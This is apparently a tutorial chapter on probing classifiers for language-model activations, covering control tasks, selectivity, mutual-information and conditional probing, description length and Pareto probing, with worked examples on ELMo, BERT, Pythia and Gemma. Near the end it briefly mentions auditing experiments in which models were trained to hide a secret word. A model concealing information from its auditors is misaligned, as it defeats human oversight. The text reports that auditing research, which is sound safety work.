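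### The reversal between ELMo's layers

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), as probes in several earlier studies had. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0), so the higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

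Their proposed explanation is that the first layer is closer to the input, so the word is easier to identify. Knowing the word helps a lot with tagging, so the probe's extra 0.6 points may come from word identity rather than a better representation of grammar. The control scores fit this explanation, since the linear probe learned 71.2% of the random labels from the first layer and 65.2% from the second.

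This result doesn't establish that the second layer is better. Stanford NLP writes that it "merely reopens the question". Hewitt and Liang also describe the second layer as more selective with every probe on both tasks, but their bilinear probe was more selective on the first layer (6.7) than on the second (6.2).

### Comparing with an untrained model

In an older check, the researcher keeps the real labels but trains the same kind of probe on activations from a network with the same architecture and random weights. If this probe does as well as the one trained on the original model's activations, training the model added nothing that this kind of probe could detect.

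An untrained model tests whether a probe's score depends on anything the model learned, which a control task can't do because it only tests what the probe can do with arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang built a baseline from ELMo's word vectors, which represent each word without its context, and an untrained layer to combine them. A linear probe on this baseline still had a selectivity of 20.6. The word vectors come from a trained network that processes spelling, so the probe could probably use regularities such as "-ly" for adverbs, which help predict real tags but not random ones. From the selectivity alone, someone might have wrongly concluded that the untrained layer had learned some grammar.

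The untrained baseline can also mislead in the other direction, by making a trained layer look as if it had learned nothing about parts of speech. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.1% part-of-speech accuracy on the baseline and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 1.6 on the baseline and 8.8 on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the second layer can't rely on word identity in the same way, so they must use something that emerged in training. Going by these numbers, I think "must" is too strong, because the probe still learned 88.2% of the random labels from that layer.

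Probes often scored nearly as well on untrained models as on trained ones, so critics attributed the scores to the probe's own learning. Some researchers replaced accuracy with measures such as description length, which also takes the probe's complexity into account. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) attributed much of the problem to the data. In edge probing, the probe gets the averaged activations of a phrase, or of two phrases, and predicts a grammatical or semantic label, such as "person" for "Barack Obama". Across 17 edge probing datasets, they found that many test items also occur in the training data. By their count, a classifier that only memorised items could solve 87% of one widely used test set for labelling people, places and organisations, but only 3% of a test set for relations between nouns.

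They then trained probes on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019, and on randomly initialised copies of both. When they removed the test items that memorisation could solve, probes on the random models lost more accuracy than probes on the trained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets. On a task that divides sentences into short phrases, the linear probe lost 12% of its accuracy with trained BERT and 25% with random BERT. In three of the other six datasets, memorisation could solve fewer than 8% of the items, so removing them changed little. A small gap between a trained and an untrained model can mean that the test was too easy, and removing the items that memorisation can solve is a simple way to check.

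### The control has to match the shortcut

Hewitt and Liang's control gives each word a fixed label because word identity is the obvious shortcut in part-of-speech tagging. Other tasks have different shortcuts, which a control based on words could miss.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, needed a different control. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to write out their reasoning on 25 tasks and saved the activations at every token. They then ran each question again with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt with one of the saved vectors. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Linear probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

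The shortcut here is position. Vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance by working out how far into the reasoning a vector came from. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this:

- The *origin control* gives every vector at the same position one random label, whichever question it came from. A probe can solve it only by identifying the position.
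- The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. If 30 of 100 vectors at the tenth token were recovering, 30 still are, but at random. A probe can do better than chance only by learning how often each position succeeds.

For Llama, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.62 on the origin control and 0.55 on the within-position control. Subtracting these from the real score of 0.84 gives selectivities of 0.22 and 0.28. Position therefore accounts for only a small part of the real score.

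The choice of control can change the sign of a probe's selectivity. On a task about judging causes, Qwen's probe had an AUROC of 0.524, with a selectivity of −0.021 against the origin control and +0.042 against the within-position control. Both selectivity values are small compared with the variation between test folds, so the sensible conclusion is that the probe found almost nothing. Reporting only one control could have made this result look like a faint success or a clear failure, depending on the control.

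Neither control rules out every shortcut. Vectors from easier questions might recover the answer more often at every position. A probe that detected easy questions would then beat both controls, even if it couldn't distinguish the vectors that recover the answer from the others in the same chain of reasoning. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for this.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) had to account for another shortcut in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, which studies Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. One of their probes reads the last word before a verb, in openings like "The keys to the cabinet", and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. Every sentence has at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, so a singular noun right before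 the verb is a clue that the verb is plural. Guessing from the last word alone gets 84.7% right, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common answer. Wang and colleagues therefore based the control labels on that last word. The real probe reached about 93%, which is about 26 points better than always guessing the more common answer but only about 8 points better than guessing from the last word.

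### When random labels are easier than real ones

Selectivity can be negative even when a probe has found something real. Wang and colleagues tested 12 properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. Selectivity was negative at every point in both models for two of the properties: the distance between a word and its grammatical parent, and the number of steps from a word to the root of the sentence's grammatical tree.

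Both properties depend heavily on context. "Flights" might be next to its parent in one sentence and five words away in another, but its random control label never changes. Word identity is easy to read from the activations, so memorising the random labels is easier than predicting either property. Selectivity for both properties rose steadily during training, and the negative values don't mean that the models lack information about sentence structure. Wang and colleagues still advise caution about their results for these two properties.

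They also ran into the opposite problem with their five probes that predict a number, such as how common a word or a sequence of words is. They scored these with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. No word or sequence in the test set occurred in the training set, so memorising the training items didn't help the control probes, and they got negative scores. Subtracting those scores made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. For example, a probe with an R² of 0.85 and a control score of −0.2 has a selectivity of 1.05. Some of their selectivities did exceed 1, the maximum R². A split like this already prevents the probe from succeeding by memorising whole items, so the control adds little and makes the result harder to interpret.

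### How much weight a selectivity score can bear

Selectivity has no natural threshold, and Hewitt and Liang, who offer it as an aid to intuition, don't set one. The largest possible value depends on chance accuracy, and the control's ceiling depends on how many test items the probe saw in training, so a selectivity of 10 on one task can't be compared with a selectivity of 10 on another. Researchers can also raise selectivity without learning anything new about the model. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10 raised it from 26.0 to 33.0, but ELMo's activations did not change. Reporting the real score and the control score separately is therefore more informative than reporting only the difference.

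Comparisons are safer when the task, the control and the probe stay fixed and only the layer or the model changes. Even then, the control may add little information. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, control scores changed little during training, so for many properties the selectivity curve was just the accuracy curve shifted down.

Some researchers reject the distinction between reading a property and learning the task. Even if the distinction holds, a probe's selectivity doesn't show that the model uses the property, for the same reason that its accuracy doesn't. Early in training, for example, the Pythia models' predictions came to resemble the overall frequencies of words, then moved away from them as the models learned to use context. The probes' selectivity for word frequency stayed high throughout that later change. Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly the model's training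 loss responds to changes along a probe's directions, and subtracted the same measure for a control probe. They warn that even this is not evidence that the model uses the concept.

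## Does the probe tell us more than the input text already does?

Hewitt and Liang built control tasks because they thought a probe could score well by learning the task, without finding the property in the activations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject this distinction between learning the task and finding the property. They treat probing as a way to estimate how much information the activations carry about a label. This implies, awkwardly, that the activations never carry more information about the label than the text the model read.

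### Mutual information and the probe's cross-entropy

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Write T for the label and R for the activations. The uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations is its entropy,

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the probability of label t and the sum runs over all the labels. Two equally likely labels have an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy, H(T | R), is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. Mutual information is the difference between them:

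I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because that would take the true probability of every label given every possible vector. But a probe estimates those probabilities, and its expected cross-entropy is

cross-entropy = H(T | R) + KL

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average number of extra bits that the probe's wrong probabilities cost. It is zero if the probe's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. So cross-entropy is never lower than H(T | R), and

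I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

For example, suppose two labels are equally common overall, and every vector makes one of them 90% likely. Then H(T | R) is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A probe that always gives the likelier label a probability of only 70% has a cross-entropy of 0.64 bits, so it shows that the activations carry at least 0.36 bits. A better probe could raise that figure to at most 0.53 bits.

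The probe with the lowest cross-entropy therefore gives the tightest estimate, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. This works only if researchers compare probes by their cross-entropy on held-out data.

Pimentel and colleagues call Hewitt and Liang's question, whether a probe reveals linguistic structure in the representation or just learns the task, a "false dichotomy". A probe that memorises that "quick" is an adjective and "quickly" is an adverb can tag those words in new sentences only because the activations identify the word, and a word's identity is information about its part of speech. On their view, a probe that learns the task well has extracted more of the information in the activations. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising a lot of words.

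### Why activations hold no more information than the text

The data-processing inequality is a theorem which says that processing data can't add information about anything else. A language model computes its activations from the input text, S, by a fixed procedure. Someone who has the text and the model could compute the activations for themselves, so the activations can't tell them anything about the label that the text did not:

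I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

To show that the activations also hold no less information than the sentence, Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two sentences, and no two positions within a sentence, produce exactly the same vector. One could then, in principle, recover the sentence from a vector. Applying the inequality from vector to sentence gives I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S), so the two quantities must be equal.

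They consider it a mild assumption that different sentences produce different vectors, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors of real numbers, so randomly drawn vectors would coincide with probability zero. This argument ignores that a network's activations aren't random draws and that computers store them with limited precision. In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at one token could preserve at most the text up to that token. Also, two vectors count as different even if they differ only in a distant decimal place, so a layer can make a property almost impossible to recover without losing any mutual information about it.

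If a layer "encodes" whatever it has mutual information with, then under the uniqueness assumption every layer encodes everything the text reveals. "Layer 20 encodes whether the request is harmful" would be just as true of layer 1, of an untrained network and of the request itself. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of a function that assigns a different whole number to each sentence. These numbers have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's activations do, although they would be useless to almost anyone.

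Researchers who say that a layer encodes a property usually mean that the property is easy to extract from it. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this reading and urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously, but they don't attempt a definition themselves.

### Control functions and gain

Even without such a definition, we can compare the activations with a simpler source of information. Pimentel and colleagues do this with a control function, c, which strips information from the activations. Theirs removes the context by turning the vector for "book" in a particular sentence into a vector for the word "book" in general. They define the gain as

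gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

and estimate it by training one probe on the word-level vectors and another on the activations, then subtracting the second probe's cross-entropy from the first's.

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" reports tests of a multilingual version of BERT on eleven languages. Each estimate used the best of 50 networks with different settings, chosen by performance on validation data. The main control was fastText, which provides one vector per word based partly on its spelling. For parts of speech in English, the probe's cross-entropy was 0.23 bits on BERT and 0.39 bits on fastText, a gain of 0.16 bits for BERT. The estimated gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages.

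For dependency labels, which mark how a word relates to its grammatical parent (as its subject or object, for example), the gain was positive in every language. It was largest in English, where the probe's cross-entropy was 0.45 bits on BERT and 1.00 on fastText. Pimentel and colleagues describe this as at most 12% more information than the control, where the 12% is a share of the label's total entropy of 4.48 bits. But the 0.55-bit gain removes more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left, so "at most 12%" makes BERT's contribution sound smaller than it was.

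The results also depended on the control. With a simpler control that gives each word its own vector and ignores spelling, the gain for parts of speech was positive in all eleven languages, ranging from 7% to 31% of the label's entropy.

The true gain can't be negative, because removing the context from a vector cannot add information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates, such as −0.13 bits in Turkish, to the difficulty of training the probes on limited data. Each probe's cross-entropy includes a KL term that measures how far its predictions are from the best possible ones. If this term is larger for the probe on BERT than for the probe on fastText, the estimated gain can fall below zero.

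Perfect probes would remove this error, but would also make the result uninformative about BERT. The gain would then be the information that the rest of a sentence adds about a word's part of speech beyond the word itself. That is a fact about the language, so the gain would be the same for every model that satisfies the uniqueness assumption. Models differ in how close a realistic probe can get to this gain, and Pimentel and colleagues' framework treats that as estimation error.

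### Can a control tell the two apart?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy by rearranging the same equation:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

A probe's cross-entropy can be low because the activations are informative, which makes I(T; R) high, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes the KL divergence low.

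For a single probe, this doesn't really support the dichotomy, because KL can't be negative, so the cross-entropy can be far below H(T) only if the mutual information is high. But Zhu and Rudzicz's distinction matters in practice because most conclusions from probing are comparisons between layers or models. Suppose the label's entropy is 1 bit. One layer has a mutual information of 0.7 bits and its probe has a KL of 0.1, giving a cross-entropy of 0.4. Another layer has a mutual information of 0.8 and a KL of 0.3, giving a cross-entropy of 0.5. The first layer gets the better score although it carries less information about the label.

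They also show that selectivity and gain are equivalent under certain conditions. If researchers calculate selectivity from cross-entropy instead of accuracy, both measures have the same error, up to terms that don't depend on the activations. That error is the probe's KL divergence on the real task minus its KL divergence on the control, so either measure works well only if the probe fits the real task and the control about equally well.

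But the proof requires ideal randomisation, where the control labels are unrelated to the activations and the control function leaves no information about the real labels. Neither original method meets these conditions, so the equivalence doesn't apply to them. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, a word such as "book" has the same random label every time, which is how their linear probe got 71% of the random labels right. Pimentel and colleagues' control function deliberately keeps the word.

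Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments also show little agreement between selectivity and gain. They trained probes with over 10,000 settings and ranked them by each criterion. The Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within a single criterion gives correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. That comparison mainly suggests that rankings of probes are fragile, so choosing by gain instead of selectivity could easily lead to a different probe.

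### Usable information

Hewitt and colleagues accept the data-processing argument, but conclude from it that the goal of probing isn't to estimate mutual information. They use a theory of usable information that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, which makes the family of probes part of the definition. Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. Then H_V(T | R) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any probe in V can reach using R, and the usable information is

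I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T) is the lowest cross-entropy that a probe can reach without seeing R. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, the data-processing inequality no longer applies, and processing can *create* usable information.

Their example is an encrypted document. The encrypted and decrypted versions have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the code. But a linear probe would get almost nothing from the encrypted version and might do well on the decrypted one. Similarly, a language model can turn text into activations that let a simple probe read a property it couldn't read from the text.

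The claim that a layer "encodes" a label can now be false. For example, layer 20 might have 0.5 bits of information about the label that linear probes can use, while layer 1 has only 0.1. Such a claim must specify the family of probes, and researchers disagree about which family to choose.

### Conditional probing

There are two ways to compare activations with a baseline, B, such as the word vectors from before the model's first layer. Hewitt and colleagues call the usual one baselined probing. It trains one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, then takes the difference:

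baselined = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | R)

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can mislead when the activations and the input text contain different information. For example, activations might reveal a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it open, as with "book", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words aren't ambiguous, so the baseline would score much better overall, and the difference would be negative. A researcher would conclude that the activations add nothing, although they contain the information the baseline lacks.

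Conditional probing avoids this by giving the second probe both sources:

conditional = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline vector joined end to end with the activations, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. Comparing the two probes measures only what the activations add to the baseline, without penalizing them for lacking information the baseline already supplies.

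They used conditional probing to re-examine ELMo's two layers. Hewitt and Liang had suspected that the first layer's higher accuracy came from word identity. With linear probes and coarse part-of-speech tags, baselined probing gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. So the first layer still adds slightly more usable part-of-speech information to the word vectors than the second does, but about half of its apparent lead arose because the second layer had lost information that the word vectors already provide.

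RoBERTa, which has twelve layers, showed a similar pattern. Part-of-speech information declined in the later layers on the baselined measure, but the part that the word vectors don't supply remained until much deeper in the network. Conditioning didn't change the trend across layers for named entities or sentiment.

In theory, the conditional figure cannot be lower than the baselined one, because a probe with both sources can give the baseline no weight. For sentiment in ELMo's first layer, however, the conditional figure was 0.17 bits and the baselined one was 0.18, presumably because of noise in training and testing the probes. Differences of about 0.01 bits in these results are therefore too small to interpret.

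### An example with refusals

Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether a model will refuse a prompt, and the model refuses half of the prompts in the dataset, so the label's entropy is 1 bit. The researcher trains three probes of the same kind, one on activations from a middle layer, one on simple features of the text, such as which words occur in it, and one on both.

| Input to the probe | Cross-entropy (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
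|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Text features | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The probe on the activations alone seems to supply 0.52 bits. But the text features alone supply 0.50 bits, and adding the activations to them lowers the cross-entropy only from 0.50 to 0.45. The activations therefore add 0.05 bits, about a tenth of the probe's own score. Baselined probing would have given 0.02 bits, because it also subtracts the 0.03 bits that only the text features supply.

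Whether 0.05 bits is a real contribution depends on how much the figure varies between training runs and test sets, and on how good the text features are. With greedy decoding, the prompt completely determines what a given model does, so it contains the full 1 bit, and a second copy of the model run on the same prompt would predict every refusal. A text classifier better than a list of words might reach 0.45 bits by itself, leaving the activations with little or nothing to add. The probe's contribution beyond the text therefore always depends on the text classifier used for comparison.

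A probe can predict a model's behaviour much better than a text classifier does without explaining that behaviour. The last-layer probe for "yes" and "no" answers would beat almost any text classifier by a wide margin, yet it explains almost nothing. The model may still use what a probe reads even when the probe adds nothing to predictions made from the text. For example, a model might refuse a request because it represents the request as harmful, even if a list of suspicious words predicts its refusals equally well.

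### How far surface features can go

*Excess Separability*, the study of benchmark questions in training data, shows how much a text baseline can matter. One of its datasets, WikiMIA, contains Wikipedia passages from before and after a model's training cutoff. The two groups differ in topic and vocabulary, so a high probe score on WikiMIA is not evidence that the model remembers the older passages. In the study, a classifier trained on surface features, such as character sequences, text length and a different language model's scores, separated the groups with about 86% accuracy without running any of the tested model's layers.

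In two parts of the Pile, a large training corpus, the seen and unseen texts came from the same sources, and the surface classifier was right 49% to 52% of the time. A successful probe there would have been much better evidence of memory, but the study found no sign of it in its tests on these texts.

It also found that subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's can be badly misleading. In simulations with no memory to find, a test based on this difference gave a false positive 3% of the time when the surface classifier had 96 inputs, and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The larger classifier had to fit more weights from the same few hundred examples, so its accuracy was 57%, compared with 65% for the smaller one, and this made the probe look better. Conditional probing could have the opposite problem, since adding thousands of activations to a small set of text features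 may cause overfitting and hide what the activations really contribute. Both comparisons need probes that fit each set of inputs about equally well.

The study also uses only activations from before the model is given the answer to a benchmark question, a rule that applies directly to behaviour labels. Later activations could reveal whether the model assigns that answer a high probability, and a model tends to do better on questions it has seen. A probe on those later activations would only redescribe the model's higher accuracy, when the aim was to find its source.

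### Activation-reading tools against transcripts

A careful reader can learn much more from a text than a list of its surface features captures. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, tested whether tools that read activations help such a reader. In its system, CHIVE, an AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt to find the cause, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

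In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had to explain code containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave a second agent, Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and a description of one edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of the agent could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

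- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of a vector of activations.
- A *sparse autoencoder* splits a vector into a small number of active features, each with a short label.

On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the agent had an AUROC of 0.814 with the transcript alone, and 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812 with the three tools respectively. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with two of them, falling from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. The result also held for a second target model and for different numbers of tool calls.

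The agent used the tools' output, which changed between 8% and 16% of its yes-or-no judgements, sometimes for the worse. In one case, Gemma had looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user never mentioned, because the name was a default setting in an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. With only the transcript, the agent had leaned towards the correct answer, but after reading the descriptions it wrongly decided that changing the default would make no difference.

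One analysis is close to conditional probing. A judge model looked for clues in the autoencoder's descriptions that supported the proposed cause. It found some for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that did not. The clues alone predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.60. But adding them to the agent's predictions from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so nearly everything useful in the clues was already visible in the text.

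Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, as we might expect if their activations hold usable information that the transcript lacks. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small open models, to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. After training on the same data, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

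None of the three tools is a probing classifier, and a probe trained for this task might do better. The agents also could not edit the prompt or the activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment they were meant to predict. Nobody knows how predictable the outcomes are, so the transcript alone may have let the agents predict most of what anyone could. The results don't establish whether activations lack the relevant causal information or current tools fail to extract it. In a blog post about the results, Karvonen and colleagues recommend that people using such tools to investigate a model separate what the transcript shows from what only the tools reveal.

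In earlier tests, similar tools helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In those cases, the activations often contained information that was not in the prompt, such as a secret word the model had learned to hide.

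## Why should a simple probe count for more than a complex one?

How much usable information a layer has depends on which probes we allow, and most researchers allow only simple ones, usually linear. There are three separate reasons to prefer them. A simple probe can compute less on its own, so a good score is due more to the activations. The model's later layers may also read activations in simple ways, in which case a simple probe finds roughly what those layers could find. Finally, simple explanations are easier for people to understand.

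### The case for and against linear probes

A linear probe can usually learn less of a task by itself than a larger probe can, but whether a probe is linear is an imperfect guide to how much it can learn. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still got most of their random labels right. The number of activations a probe reads also matters. For a yes-or-no label, a linear probe on 3,584 activations has 3,585 adjustable numbers, while a probe with ten hidden units that reads 100 activations has 1,021.

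The argument from later layers depends on how a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, processes activations. Its main components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Barez and colleagues explain that both start by multiplying the activations by tables of weights. So, leaving aside some rescaling, if a linear probe can read a property, the next component could read it in its first step.

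Probes with a hidden layer are still worth considering, because the model itself could extract a property that a simpler probe would miss. Each MLP block in the model multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, which makes it a network with one hidden layer.

Alain and Bengio justified linear probes on the grounds that a classifier has to produce something its final, linear layer can use. This is a good argument for using a linear probe on the last layer to find the label the network learned to predict, but a weaker one for using it to find parts of speech at layer 20. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) cites Saphra and Lopez's objection that training rarely aims to make other information linearly separable, so we shouldn't expect it to be.

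Some networks encode information non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in "onion" representations, where the size of the activations matters as well as their direction. A linear probe can miss information stored this way. Suppose a property holds whenever a pair of activations is far from zero in any direction. A linear probe divides the plane with a straight line, and no straight line separates the points near zero from a ring around them.

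A linear probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels. Researchers first thought that a model trained on the board game Othello encoded the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes could read the board if the labels distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's, instead of black from white.

The evidence about large language models is mixed. In 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known case of a pretrained model storing a causal variable non-linearly. Researchers had found features that need more than one dimension, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, but a linear probe can still pick out each day. Barez and colleagues list further counterexamples up to 2026 and conclude that the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions, is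 a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

Simple probes are easier to understand, which makes them more practical to use. A linear probe gives researchers a direction that they can measure, add or remove. But a probe's simplicity isn't evidence about what the model does. If a model represents a property by distance from zero, the best linear account of that property will be wrong, even though it is easy to state.

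### Charging a probe for its complexity

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure how much work a probe does, so that researchers don't have to fix its complexity in advance. Imagine that Alice has a dataset of activations and labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each label costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. If Alice and Bob both had the same trained probe, she could use shorter codes for the labels it considers likely, and the total cost would be

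−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where p(yᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label for example i. This is the probe's cross-entropy added up over the dataset. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice also has to pay for it. The description length is the cost of the labels plus the cost of the probe. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary labels can predict them cheaply, but is itself expensive to send.

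The *variational code* charges for the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob first agree on the probe's architecture and on a prior, which is a probability distribution for each weight before training. Alice then trains a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The distribution can stay wide if the weight's exact value matters little, but has to be narrow if the predictions depend on it. The total cost is

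KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

where α is the prior, β is the trained distribution, and E is the average over weights θ drawn from β. The KL term is the cost of the probe in bits, and the rest is the cost of the labels. Training minimises the total, so the probe becomes more complex only when this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the probe.

For example, suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Encoding the weight takes 0 bits if training leaves its distribution unchanged, and about 3.3 bits if training moves it to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

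The *online code* never sends the weights. It works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and the training procedure, and divide the dataset into blocks.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits each.
3. Both train a probe on that block. They use the same data and settings, so they get the same probe.
4. Alice uses the probe to send the second block. Both then retrain on the first two blocks, and she uses the new probe to send the third.
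5. They continue until Bob has all the labels.

Here is the calculation for 1,000 labels with two possible values, using invented costs per label for a real task and a control task.

| Block | Labels | Real task: bits per label | Real task: bits | Control task: bits per label | Control task: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.9 | 180 |
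| 4 | 600 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.7 | 420 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 360 | | 795 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 1,000 bits. The real task takes less than half as many bits as the control because the probe starts predicting well after 100 examples. With random labels, it needs many more examples before it improves much.

Although the online code doesn't send any weights, Voita and Titov can still estimate how many of its bits are due to learning the probe. They subtract the total cross-entropy of a probe trained on the whole dataset from the length of the online code. If that probe needed 150 bits for all 1,000 real labels, the other 210 of the online code's 360 bits would be due to learning it.

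### What description length found in ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech and control tasks and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. These older results show how far description length and accuracy can diverge. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors. Each cell gives the part-of-speech result first and the control result second.

| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
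|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, because the word vectors lack context, which only the real labels depend on. But memorising the random labels takes a much more complex probe. The variational code for this control task is 267 kilobits, compared with 163 for the real task.

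The difference is larger at layer 1, where the real labels take 85 kilobits, or about 0.09 bits per word, and the random labels take 470 kilobits. The variational method also removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. It kept 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer on the real task and 137 to 481 on the control task. Training therefore sets the probe size, which Hewitt and Liang had to search for by hand.

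Description length was also more stable than accuracy. In eight of ten probe settings at layer 0, comparing accuracies identified the wrong task as the real one, while the real task always had the shorter description length. Changing only the random seed could change which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy, but their description lengths stayed clearly different.

The method doesn't solve every problem with accuracy. In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced the weights above them with random ones. For parts of speech, the variational code was 483 kilobits on the word vectors, 209 on the trained model's first layer and 273 on the random model's. The random layer therefore shortened the code by about three-quarters as much as the trained layer did. The variational and online codes can also disagree. On a task about whether two phrases refer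 to the same thing, the trained model's second layer had a slightly longer variational code than the random model's (56.8 versus 54.3 kilobits) but a clearly shorter online code (55 versus 65).

The number of bits also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model. If the first two blocks in the worked example were a single block of 200, the online code for the real task would be 400 bits instead of 360. The variational code depends on the prior, as Pimentel and colleagues point out in *Pareto Probing*. If someone divides all the activations by ten, the weight in the earlier example needs a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 to have the same effect, and encoding it under the same prior takes 72 bits instead of 3.3. Voita and Titov used a different prior, under which training tends to remove units, but every prior includes assumptions about what counts as simple. Description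 lengths are therefore most useful for comparing tasks or layers under the same settings.

### Accuracy at every level of complexity

Earlier in 2020, Pimentel had argued for using the best-performing probe. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues conclude that neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough by itself. If we select only for accuracy, we learn about the sentence rather than the activations. Considering simplicity alone favours activations that do little more than make the word easy to identify.

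"Pareto Probing: Trading Off Accuracy for Complexity" proposes training many probes of different complexity on the same activations and plotting accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto-optimal probes form a curve, called the frontier, which shows the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. If one layer's frontier is above another's everywhere, we can prefer that layer without deciding how complex a probe should be.

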